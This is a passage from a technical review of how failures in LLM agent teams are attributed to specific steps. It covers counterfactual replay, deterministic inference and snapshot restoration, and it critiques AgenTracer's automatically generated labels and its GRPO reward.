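Canale and Soulis state that causal repair measures whether an intervention works, not where the failure began. In their example, a worker skips the policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnoser can earn full credit either by making the worker read the document at step 5 or by making it issue the right refund at step 40. Only one of these answers would match a root-cause label, so they recommend adding such labels for studies of why agents fail.

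Diagnosers used the two kinds of repair about equally often. In 419 diagnoses they made the worker read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order, and in 373 they redid the faulty operation directly. The average scores were similar, at +41.1 and +46.5 points, although the two groups involved different mixes of failures.

A diagnoser can sometimes repair a failure without knowing what the missing information is. In 17 of the 33 failures from the level with images, the worker had never opened an attachment. A diagnoser could often repair these by telling the worker to open one, and the two text-only models did about as well on this level as many models that could see the images.

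### Repairs chosen with the wrong agent

In *ReplayRCA*, the worker that failed also carries out the rest of the repaired run. Liao and Liang measured the drawbacks of using a stronger model for the replays instead.

They took 60 failed ALFWorld runs by Qwen2.5-7B and prepared about six candidate replacement actions at each of three steps. They selected the best replacement twice, once by replaying every candidate five times with the 7B model and once by doing the same with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. They then measured how much each choice helped the 7B model in continuations they had not used for the selection.

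Repairs chosen by replaying with the 7B model raised that model's success rate by 0.82. Repairs chosen by replaying with the 14B model raised it by 0.57, which is 0.25 less (90 percent interval 0.19 to 0.32). Adding replays with the 14B model increased the gain slowly. Twenty replays per candidate produced a gain of 0.63, the same as one replay per candidate with the 7B model.

One reason is that the larger model often succeeds without help, so its replays cannot reveal that the smaller model needs a repair. But the loss was still 0.17 in the 41 runs where the larger model usually failed from the step that was best for the smaller one.

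The two models can also benefit from opposite repairs. Liao and Liang took the 37 runs where the preferred repair had differed between the models and replayed both repairs 30 more times with each model. On average, the 7B model's success rate was 0.33 higher with its preferred repair than with the other model's, and the 14B model's was 0.18 higher. The reversal was statistically clear for both models in only eight of the 37 runs, so complete reversals may be uncommon.

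Even a newer version of the same agent can be a poor substitute for the old one when choosing repairs. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on repairs that had worked, then used the new versions to choose repairs for the old one. The loss was 0.55 to 0.60, more than twice the loss with the 14B model. The new versions no longer needed a repair at 73 to 82 percent of the positions where the old version had needed one. A developer who updates an agent should therefore check old repairs before reusing them.

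The disagreement in ALFWorld was mostly about where to intervene. When the researchers fixed the position, the repairs chosen with the 14B model or with Llama-3.1-8B matched the 7B model's own in 86 to 90 percent of cases. The problem is therefore especially relevant to failure attribution, which tries to find the step responsible for the failure.

The size of the loss depends on the tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, choosing with the 14B model lowered the reward by 0.07, while choosing well instead of at random raised it by only 0.16. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the gain from choosing well was 0.10 and the loss from using a substitute was 0.03. The researchers tried to repair the failures of only small agents, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger agents may differ less from each other.

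DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures in OpsWorld, so the diagnosers' scores mostly measure how well a model can repair that worker. Another worker might need different repairs, which could change the ranking.

### Applying the score to teams

The formula could also apply to a team of agents. The program would have to restore every agent's history and the shared files and tools, then let the whole team continue from the chosen step.

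Spontaneous recovery varied widely in the placebos that Huang and colleagues ran on teams. MathChat recovered in 42.1 percent of failed runs on school word problems, 28.0 percent on olympiad problems and only 1.0 percent on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. MetaGPT and ChatDev, two teams modelled on software companies, recovered in 1.0 and 8.0 percent on MMLU, and MrlX recovered in 9.5 percent on research questions. Different models produced some of these runs, so the tasks may not explain all of the variation, but a developer can't take a recovery rate from one set of tasks and subtract it on another.

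In OpsWorld, the program can delete free text because the important actions are operations such as refunds and cancellations. The rule against advice would be harder to enforce in a multi-agent team, where a message to another agent is often the action itself. In the bus run, for example, a diagnoser could put the address of the current table into the orchestrator's first request and earn a high score for changing a step that had nothing wrong with it.

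Selecting only repeatable failures would also exclude more runs from some teams than from others. A test that allows at most one recovery in five would probably exclude many of MathChat's failures on word problems. Developers most need a placebo in these cases, to tell a repair from luck.

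## Restoring a run exactly: randomness in models, tools and snapshots

*ReplayRCA* relies on OpsWorld's deterministic tools, but most agent teams use hosted models, live websites and programs that run several tasks at once. Any of these can make a replay differ from the original run even when nobody edits a step.

Experimenters have three main ways to control randomness: fixing the random seed, replaying recorded answers as SymTrace does, and using a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the tools and their data. Recorded answers help only up to the changed step.

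| Source of difference | Fixed seed | Recorded answers, before the changed step | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling by the model | Removes it, if the server applies the seed correctly | Remove it | No help |
| Rounding that depends on other requests | No help | Remove it | Helps only if the model runs inside it on deterministic software |
| A changed or retired model | No help | Remove it | Helps only if it includes the model's weights |
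| Live websites and tools | No help | Remove it, but don't recreate changes to files or accounts | Removes it |
| Message order among concurrent agents | No help | Remove it, if the log keeps the order and the replay enforces it | No help |
| Hidden program state | Restores random numbers only, and only if the program restarts from the beginning | Often rebuild it, if the program itself runs again | Helps only if the snapshot includes it |

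### Sampling and seeds

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) using a sequence of random numbers that the computer calculates from a starting number, called the seed. If the seed and the probabilities are the same, the model picks the same tokens.

On a shared server, each request also needs to keep its own place in that sequence. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by tying the random numbers to the request instead of its position in the batch. SGLang, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has a deterministic mode. However, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeded outputs in that mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the same batch used a different sampling method.

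Hosted models offer less reproducibility. OpenAI describes outputs with a fixed seed as "mostly deterministic", and Microsoft warns that they can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration stay the same. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, none of four repeats matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled. They could not rule out that an intermediate service had discarded the seed in the hosted test.

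Settings can disappear in the same way. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a gateway (a service that passes requests to model providers) that accepted a temperature of 1.5 for GPT-5.5, which does not support the setting. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either, so experimenters cannot replay its runs at temperature 0.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

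A model uses no random numbers at temperature 0, but its answers still vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

A model can answer the same prompt differently because the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the graphics processor splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The answer therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the server, which the experimenter neither sees nor controls. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that the explanation many people had given, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, is rarely the reason, since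 the operations a model uses to produce text normally give identical results when repeated on identical input.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

One changed token is usually enough to change the rest. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a busy server with answers to the same requests processed one at a time. Often hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after it most answers matched at almost no positions. An agent's actions can change too. In *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), changing the batch shape altered the function call in 2 of 188 queries. Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't hide the problem,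 because rounding also shifts the probabilities the model samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the largest shifts for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

A private server with no other users removes most of this variation, and *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. However, *BlockLock* found that a model running the default attention software on an Nvidia H100 gave different answers to the same prompt even when that prompt was alone in the batch. The variation stopped when the researchers switched that software off.

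Replay can itself slightly change the model's calculations. In the original bus run, the coder's model wrote its earlier messages one token at a time, but a replay may supply them as finished text, which the model processes all at once. Xin and colleagues point out that the standard software groups the sums differently in these two cases, so the same conversation can produce slightly different numbers.

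### What deterministic inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the operations that depended on batch size with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. On a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang in the same month, and vLLM, another popular program for serving models, also has one.

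These modes can slow a server substantially. Gond and colleagues measured a 24 to 36 percent loss of throughput in SGLang, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent in vLLM. The slowdown affects everyone on the server, including users who don't need identical answers. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second in total. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931, but adding one that needed determinism instead lowered it to 415.

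By November 2026, making outputs repeatable slowed generation much less than before. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between routines as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routine in advance. With Detent, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. With seeded sampling, all 512 test answers repeated exactly, and throughput fell by 8 to 16 percent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead.

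LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks it using a fixed order of summation, and returns to the last matching token if the check fails. It suits an experimenter who shares a server because only requests that need determinism go through the check. CoRun processes prompts one at a time, then generates text in a batch of constant size, filling empty places with dummy requests. It works well for hundreds of simultaneous replays, but for a single replay it was slower than vLLM's deterministic mode at batch sizes above 64.

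All these guarantees apply to a fixed setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results only with the same type of processor, software versions, number format and division of the model between processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change answers at temperature 0. Repeating a run exactly requires recording all these details along with the messages.

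### Changed models, live tools and message order

Hosted models also change over time. OpenAI switched the name "chat-latest" to a new model on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. On 25 September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It kept the models' names the same and advised developers to rerun evaluations that use images.

A dated version protects against such changes only while it remains available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11 December 2026 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Recorded answers can still replay an old run up to the changed step, but another model then has to continue it, and Liao and Liang found that a repair that helps one model may not help another. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids the need to switch models.

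Live tools cause a similar problem after the edit. If the correction in the bus run sends the searcher to a page it didn't open in the original run, the log has no recorded response to return. A self-hosted copy of the website can return that page, provided the copy includes it. *Causal Agent Replay* does not cover real tools with side effects.

In the bus team, only one agent acts at a time. If two searchers worked in parallel, the orchestrator would read whichever result arrived first, and that order might change its plan. Setting a random seed doesn't control the order, and if both searchers draw from one sequence of random numbers, the order also determines which numbers each gets.

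Such timing effects can now arise even with a single agent. Since September 2026, GPT-6 Astra has been able to keep working while a tool runs and receive the result later. Since 30 October, OpenAI's Agents API has condensed long conversations in the background unless developers turn this off, so the moment when a summary replaces the full text may vary between runs.

An experimenter can record the order of events and enforce it during replay, as SymTrace does up to the changed step. After that step, the recorded order may no longer make sense, because the edit can change how long each agent takes.

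### Identical snapshots that continued differently

A snapshot can also omit state that nobody knew about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a simple case in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. They restored saved database files, but the program kept using a copy in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

Hosted models can also have hidden state. OpenAI's API can preserve a model's earlier reasoning between requests. According to the changelog, GPT-6.2 handles this differently when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, as counterfactual replay often does.

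In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce published an experiment measuring how much a missing piece of state can matter. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to fill in hidden entries of a grid. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that knew the right entries and retried failed tool calls up to ten times per entry. The tools failed at random, in 5 percent of calls in one condition and 20 percent in the other.

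The researchers took snapshots at 24 points, covering six subject areas, two settings for the number of hidden entries and two stages of the run. They checked each snapshot with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the saved data changes. The check detected a deliberate change to a single field in all 45 tests. They then restored each snapshot in a new process with the same seed as the live run and compared what happened next in the two runs.

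| Compared with the live run | Runs that differed, 5% tool failures | Runs that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run from the beginning, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with its position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots recorded the grid and the messages but not how many random numbers the program had used. Suppose the live run had used 30. Its next tool call would take the 31st, but the restored copy would restart the sequence and take the first, so a call that worked in the live run could fail in the copy. The copies differed from the live runs about as often as the researchers would expect with unrelated random numbers (45 and 84 percent).

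Five copies of the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases because they all returned to the same state. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore miss the fault. The comparison has to include the live run or one rebuilt from its recorded steps.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also used the benchmark's own seed for every state, 18 and 24 of the 24 runs differed. They chose their main result after seeing both versions, but picked the one with fewer differences. The 24 states are not a random sample, so these figures are not estimates for other systems. Finding no differences in 24 runs also doesn't prove that a restoration is perfect. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of differences of up to 14 percent.

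The final outcome did not differ in any condition. This is unsurprising for a program that already has the answer and keeps trying, but a language model might change its plan after a failed call. If the download in the bus run failed on replay, the searcher might go to another website and happen to find the current table, and the outcome would flip for a reason unrelated to the edit. Nobody has yet measured how often this kind of fault changes the outcome of a run that includes a language model.

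### Exact replay and equal chances

Whether the missing random numbers matter depends on the causal claim. Let *u* stand for everything that chance decides in a run, such as the model's random choices and the tool failures. Let Y(a, u) be 1 if the run succeeds after action a, and 0 if it fails. A claim about one particular run says that the original action failed and the replacement a′ would have succeeded under the same circumstances:

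Y(a, u) = 0 and Y(a′, u) = 1

This requires exact replay, because both versions need the same u. A claim about chances means only that the replacement makes success more likely on average, so the net gain defined by Liao and Liang is positive. To test such a claim, the experimenter must replay the run repeatedly with and without the replacement, as in *ReplayRCA* and *Causal Agent Replay*. The tool failures in these replays can differ from those in the original run, as long as they occur with the same probabilities as in live runs.

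A system can fail the first test and seem to pass the second. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a standard server, one model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 math problems, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

The Salesforce snapshots could be used to estimate how likely an outcome is, but only if each copy received a new seed. With the same seed, five copies would be identical and contain no more information than one, so counting them as five independent replays would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

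Exact replay can also make an irrelevant edit look like a fix. In the earlier example, the bus team recovers three times in ten with the outdated table. In an exact replay, the placebo always reproduces the original failure. If the experimenter adds a harmless word to one message, the model's probabilities change slightly, and the run may take a completely different course and could succeed about three times in ten. When it does succeed, the extra word has changed the outcome of that run, but a developer wouldn't want to call its absence the cause of the failure.

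The difference in chances is therefore usually more useful for deciding what to repair. Exact replay is better for finding faults in the restoration itself, or for finding out whether a particular run would have succeeded if one download had not failed.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers should either run the agent from a restored state with that thing removed or changed, or use a faster method that has been tested on a representative set of failures whose causes such experiments had confirmed, and whose uncertainty has been reported.

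The second part is a *replay certificate*, a measurement of how well restored runs agree with live ones when nobody edits anything. For a claim about one run, it gives the share of restored runs that match a separate reference run under the same random draws. For a claim about probabilities, it shows that restored and live runs agree on a named measure, such as the success rate, within a margin the researchers set beforehand. The researchers should measure agreement on the system and provider they actually use, count restorations that crashed, and show that their test can detect a real difference.

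According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the replay methods they reviewed reports such a certificate. *Causal Agent Replay* proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the originals, but does not give a number.

To certify that restoring a run preserves its chance of success, researchers should choose the runs before they know the outcomes. Huang and colleagues restored successful Magentic-One runs, and most of the restored runs failed. The restoration may have been faulty, but some of the original runs had probably succeeded by luck, which even a perfect restoration would not repeat.

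Such a certificate also takes many runs. Suppose 40 percent of live runs succeed, and the researchers want to show that restored runs come within five percentage points of that. With n pairs of independent runs, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

on each side. This falls to five points at about 740 pairs, and even then the interval fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is zero. In plans for a related experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a five-point margin needs about 1,500 pairs. Few of the studies of agent failures so far have had that many runs. Checking for exact agreement takes far fewer, since a single mismatch reveals a problem, so cheap deterministic inference could make certificates much more practical for open-weight models.

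### Changing the history without changing the world

Even a perfectly restored run can answer the wrong question if the edit changes only what the agents read. In the bus run, the searcher saves the outdated table and reports this to the orchestrator. An experimenter could correct the message, the file or both:

| | File still ends in 2024 | File includes 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Placebo | Effect of the file alone |
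| Message says the file includes 2025 | Effect of the message alone | Undoing the error |

If the experimenter corrects only the message, the script still crashes, so the wording of the message alone did not cause the failure. The searcher could still be responsible, because its mistake also left the wrong file behind. Correcting only the message also creates a situation that would not normally arise, in which an accurate-sounding report describes a file that does not exist. The agents may react to this contradiction in ways that reveal little about the original run.

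To undo the error, the experimenter has to either return to the point before the download and replace the action, or correct both the message and the file. The definition of the decisive error requires this, and *ReplayRCA* does it. REFLECT's inserted message instead tests whether the agent can still recover from the damage once it has better information.

Editing only the history is the right method when the question is about the history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which showed models the same wrong claims but varied where the claims seemed to come from. The models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. Changing the text was enough because there were no files or accounts to repair.

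In *ChainSWE* (2026), another of their examples, coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5 percent when they continued from their own earlier changes. Editing the conversation would have left the faulty code in place.

Mistakes are harder to correct afterward when several agents work together, because one mistake may spread to shared files and to several agents' separate conversations. Restoring a snapshot from before the mistake avoids the need to find every copy, but only if the snapshot includes all of those files and conversations.

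## AgenTracer's labels: finding the decisive step by replay and fault injection

A tracer has to learn from failed runs whose cause of failure is already known. In 2025 the largest hand-labelled collections held only about 200 such runs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., September 2025; ICLR 2026) uses a program to produce the labels instead. The program corrects failed runs one step at a time until they succeed, and adds errors to successful runs until they fail.

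### Labels from failed and successful runs

Zhang and colleagues ran six agent systems on tasks with known answers and sorted the runs into successes and failures.

For each failed run, a language model called the analyser gets the record, any error messages from code or tools, and the correct answer. It writes a small correction for step 0, the first step. The program replaces the original action with this correction, lets the agents continue and checks the outcome. If the run still fails, the program returns to the original record and tries step 1, then step 2, and so on. It stops at the first success and labels the corrected step as the decisive error. If no correction works, the run gets no label.

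In the bus run, the analyser would begin at step 1, the orchestrator's request for the ridership table. The request is fine, but the algorithm still requires a correction, so the analyser might reword it slightly. Suppose the searcher lands on the archive page again and the replay fails. The analyser then changes step 2 so that the searcher fetches the current table, and the team answers "line 9". The program attributes the failure to the searcher without trying steps 3 to 7.

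The condition for a decisive error is that the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds. The paper's equation 4 has these values swapped, so taken literally it describes a successful run that an edit made fail.

For each successful run, the program picks K steps at random (the paper does not give K). A model corrupts the action at one of them, and the agents continue from there. If the run now fails, the program keeps it and labels the corrupted step as decisive. If the run still succeeds, the program tries another of the K steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, writes both the corrections and the planted errors.

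### The TracerTraj data

The six systems range from hand-designed teams, such as MetaGPT, to AFlow, which searches for a team structure automatically. The labelled failures form a dataset called TracerTraj-2.5K.

| | Coding | Mathematics | General agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sets | MBPP+, KodCode, Blackjack | MATH, GSM8K | GAIA, HotpotQA |
| Agent systems | MetaGPT, AutoGen, AgentPrune | AgentPrune, AFlow, AutoGen | Smolagents, OWL-Workforce |
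| Runs collected | 2,170 | 1,185 | 1,300 |
| Labelled failures | 1,288 | 630 | 558 |
| Test set | 147 | 63 | 56 |

That makes 2,476 labelled failures from 4,655 runs. The main text lists six task sets, and the appendix adds a seventh, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels come from corrected failures and how many from planted errors. The two procedures go wrong in different ways, and without this breakdown a reader who distrusts one cannot tell how much of the dataset to discount.

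They also do not account for the other 2,179 runs. Presumably these include failed runs that no correction fixed and successful runs that still succeeded after every planted error. The labelled share falls from 59 percent in coding to 43 percent on general agent tasks, perhaps because a single correction is less often enough there. If so, the dataset leaves out many of the failures with several causes, which are also the hardest to diagnose.

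### Prompts that do not match the algorithm

The appendix prints two prompts, both for programming tasks, and neither fits the algorithm well. In the first, a judge model sees the whole record and the correct answer and has to name one mistaken step, the agent responsible, and some guidance for a fix. It does not write a correction for every step in turn. The prompt has slots for previous diagnoses and for a restriction on the history, so the program may have repeated the diagnosis until a fix worked, but the paper doesn't describe this.

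In the second, the model must find the "most critical step" to attack, preferring steps that write code or make key algorithmic decisions. The algorithm picks the step at random.

The difference affects what the labels mean. If the program replayed only the steps that a judge had named, lucky successes had fewer chances to produce wrong labels, but nobody checked whether correcting an earlier step would also have made the run succeed. If the errors were planted mostly in code, engineers are labeled at fault more often than they would be if the errors had been planted at random. Zhang and colleagues may have used these prompts for some systems and the published algorithm for others.

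### Stopping at the first success

The algorithm replays each correction once and stops at the first success. Each step before the decisive one is therefore another chance for a replay to succeed by luck, and one lucky success makes the algorithm label the wrong step.

Let p be the chance that a replay succeeds although the correction was irrelevant, and let m be the number of harmless steps before the culprit. If the replays are independent and p is the same for all of them, the search stops at a harmless step with probability

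1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With ten harmless steps and p at 10 percent, the chance of blaming a harmless step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the program instead used DoVer's rule, replaying each correction three times and requiring at least two successes, an irrelevant correction would pass 2.8 percent of the time, and that chance would fall to about 25 percent.

| Chance of recovery by luck | 3 harmless steps, one replay each | 3 harmless steps, two successes in three | 10 harmless steps, one replay each | 10 harmless steps, two successes in three |
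|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 14% | 2% | 40% | 7% |
| 10% | 27% | 8% | 65% | 25% |
| 20% | 49% | 28% | 89% | 67% |
| 30% | 66% | 52% | 97% | 91% |

These figures illustrate the rule but do not estimate TracerTraj's error rate, because nobody has measured p for its six systems on its tasks. Huang and colleagues' placebo replays on other agent teams recovered between 1 and 42 percent of the time, a range that includes every value of p in the table.

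The stricter rule also applies to the decisive step. Suppose correcting that step makes the run succeed 60 percent of the time, since the agents can still make another mistake afterwards. With ten harmless steps before it and p at 10 percent, a single replay per step labels the decisive step correctly in 21 percent of runs. Requiring two successes in three replays raises this to 49 percent. In another 26 percent, the search passes over the decisive step and either ends at a later step or finds nothing.

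Neither assumption in the formula is quite right. Replaying from an early step also gives the agent at fault another chance to act correctly, which *Causal Agent Replay* calls the run-forward confound. Lucky recoveries should therefore be most common at the early steps, where the search begins.

Recovery also varies from task to task, which makes the search less likely to stop at a harmless step. If a fifth of the runs recover half the time and the rest never do, the search makes this mistake in about 20 percent of runs instead of 65 percent. Requiring two successes in three replays would barely help with those unstable runs.

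### Failures with no decisive error

The calculation so far assumes that every failed run has a single decisive step for the search to find. Some runs have none, for example because two agents made separate serious mistakes, and the search should then return no label. But the program tries every step before it gives up, so these runs have the most chances for a replay to succeed by luck and produce a wrong label.

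Suppose that 30 of 100 failed runs, each ten steps long, have a decisive error. If an irrelevant correction succeeds 10 percent of the time, about 46 of the 70 runs without a decisive error will still get a label. At most 30 labels can be correct, so most of them would be wrong.

The true share of failures with a decisive error is hard to estimate. Naagarajan and Streif measured something close to it for single agents. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. They found such a change in 66 of 596 failures (11.1 percent) by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. Across the agents and benchmarks they tested, the share ranged from 0 to 87.4 percent. On the same airline tasks, it was 35.3 percent for the Llama agent and 0 for one built on Mistral-24B.

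Their criterion is stricter than AgenTracer's. Most of the τ-bench failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while it could still reach the goal. Such a run has no irreversible mistake, but replacing the decision to give up might well make the run succeed, and AgenTracer would then label that step as the decisive error. The share of τ-bench failures with a decisive error in AgenTracer's sense is therefore probably higher than 11 percent. The wide range still makes it risky to assume that nearly every failure has one.

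### Corrections written with the answer in view

The algorithm can blame a sound step even without luck, because the analyser knows the correct answer and must write a correction for every step the algorithm reaches, whether or not the step was wrong.

In an invented coding task, modelled on an example in AgenTracer's prompt for planting errors, a user asks for a function that appends a dictionary to a tuple (a fixed sequence of values in Python). The product manager passes on the request accurately, the architect writes a plan, and the engineer writes a function that returns a list instead of a tuple. The test fails, and the engineer is at fault. But the analyser starts with the product manager and has the test's expected output, so it adds a line to the requirements saying that the result must be a tuple. The engineer then writes a correct function, and the analyser labels the product manager's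 step as the decisive error.

The correction is small and contains no code, so it arguably complies with the instruction not to reveal the complete solution. But it includes information that the product manager had no special reason to stress, and that the analyser has only because it saw the failure and the answer.

Repeated replays would not expose this mistake, because the edit works every time. A placebo would not expose it either, because the original requirements keep leading to failure and the comparison correctly shows that the extra line helps. The mistake is treating a helpful addition as proof that the original step was faulty.

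Hiding the answer from the analyser would help, but CausalFlow's corrections succeeded less often without the answer, so more failures would go unlabelled. The ban on free-text advice in *ReplayRCA* would be hard to apply to a team of agents. RAFFLES's condition that a step counts as decisive only if it is also wrong in itself seems more practical. The analyser could then skip sound steps, which would save replays and leave fewer chances for one to succeed by luck. However, the condition would again rely on a model's judgement of what counts as an error, which the replays were meant to replace.

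Informed corrections and lucky recoveries both shift labels towards the start of the run, where orchestrators and planners usually act. A tracer trained on these labels could attribute failures to those agents too often. This bias would raise its test score, because the same program labelled the test runs.

### Planted errors and other reasons to fail

Zhang and colleagues also plant errors in runs, and whenever a run then fails, they treat the corrupted step as the decisive error "by definition". Planting an error seems safer because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but the label is guaranteed to be right only if the run was certain to succeed without the corruption.

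But successful runs often fail when repeated. When Luan and colleagues reran 162 successful web runs from the start, 85 failed. Suppose half of the planted errors are fatal, the agents repair the other half, and 20 percent of replays fail for an unrelated reason. Out of 100 planted errors, 50 cause a failure, and another 10 are repaired but the run fails anyway. The program keeps all 60, so one label in six is wrong. If unrelated failures were as common as failures in the web reruns, about one label in three would be wrong. The program could estimate the rate of unrelated failures by replaying each successful run from the same step without the planted error.

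A planted error can also expose an earlier mistake that the run had recovered from. Suppose the bus run had succeeded because the coder noticed that the searcher's table stopped at 2024 and asked for a newer one. If the program corrupts the coder's action so that this check disappears, the run fails and the coder is labeled as the cause. But the searcher's mistake came first, and correcting it alone would have rescued the run, so the searcher made the decisive error by AgenTracer's own definition. Such cases may not be rare, because Huang and colleagues found at least one local mistake in more than half of the successful runs they examined.

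The two halves of the dataset therefore follow different labeling rules. In a naturally failed run, the label marks the earliest step where some correction worked. In a damaged run, it marks the step that the program damaged, even if correcting an earlier step would also have worked.

The steps before the planted error may also drift from the original run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* raises this objection against AgenTracer by name. As described, AgenTracer replaces only the chosen action and regenerates what follows, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they restored six different systems to the middle of a run. If they restarted the task and inserted the error when the agents reached the chosen step, another agent could have made a new mistake before then. No one has published how often such drift occurs. *Who&When Pro* plants its errors only after exactly replaying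 the earlier steps of the successful run.

Even when a label is correct, the failure it marks may be unnatural. The examples in the attack prompt include returning nothing instead of the tuple and adding the dictionary twice. Real mistakes by human or machine engineers are often harder to spot in a record.

### Possible checks on the labels

Zhang and colleagues call the labels high-fidelity, but they report no human check of them, no repeated replays, and no measure of how often an irrelevant correction made a failed run succeed.

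The planted failures could have provided an easy check on the step-by-step search, because the steps that caused them are supposedly known. The program could run the search on these failures and count how often it returns the planted step. If it often stopped at an earlier step, that would reveal lucky recoveries or corrections that gave too much away, although an earlier answer would occasionally be right, as in the example of the outdated table. The check would also overstate the search's accuracy on natural failures if planted errors are unusually easy to correct.

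For the naturally failed runs, the program could replay a sample of the accepted corrections, say 20 times each, alongside 20 placebos from the same step. The analyser would not have to write anything new. Over these replays, a correction that had first succeeded by luck would succeed only about as often as the placebo.

Human readers can catch a different kind of error, such as a label that blames a product manager who did nothing wrong. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a detector on more than 31,000 synthetic faulty runs, had people review 500 samples from its dataset, and they agreed with the labeled location of the error in 94.5 percent of cases. This agreement is encouraging for planted errors, but finding an anomaly is easier than finding the cause of a failure. *TrajAD* discarded synthetic runs only when the model refused or its output had the wrong format, so it apparently counted an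 error even if the agent could have recovered from it.

People agree less when they have to decide which error mattered. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in failed runs, with help from model suggestions and details of the benchmark's failure report. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, their agreement was 0.674 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers of TracerTraj would probably disagree similarly on its longer runs, and they still could not tell from the record whether a correction had worked or the agents had been lucky.

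## AgenTracer-8B: training the tracer and its results against prompted judges

Zhang and colleagues trained AgenTracer-8B on about nine-tenths of the TracerTraj labels and kept the rest for testing. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The tracer reads the whole record of a failed run, along with any error messages from code or tools. It writes out its reasoning and names one agent and one step as the cause of the failure. It doesn't replay the run, so each diagnosis takes a single model call.

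### Partial credit for a near miss

The training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences in reward. Here the model gives eight answers for each failed run, and each answer earns

R = F × (0.5 · r_step + 0.5 · r_agent)

F is a format gate. It equals 1 if the reasoning and the verdict are in the required places and 0 otherwise, so a correct diagnosis in the wrong format earns nothing. The agent term is 1 for the labelled agent and 0 for any other. The step term depends on the distance between the named step t̂ and the labelled step t\*:

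r_step = exp(−(t̂ − t\*)² / 2)

This gives 1 for the exact step, 0.607 for one step off, 0.135 for two and 0.011 for three. An answer that names the right agent but is one step off therefore earns 0.5 × 0.607 + 0.5 = 0.80. An answer that names the wrong agent and is two steps off earns 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.07.

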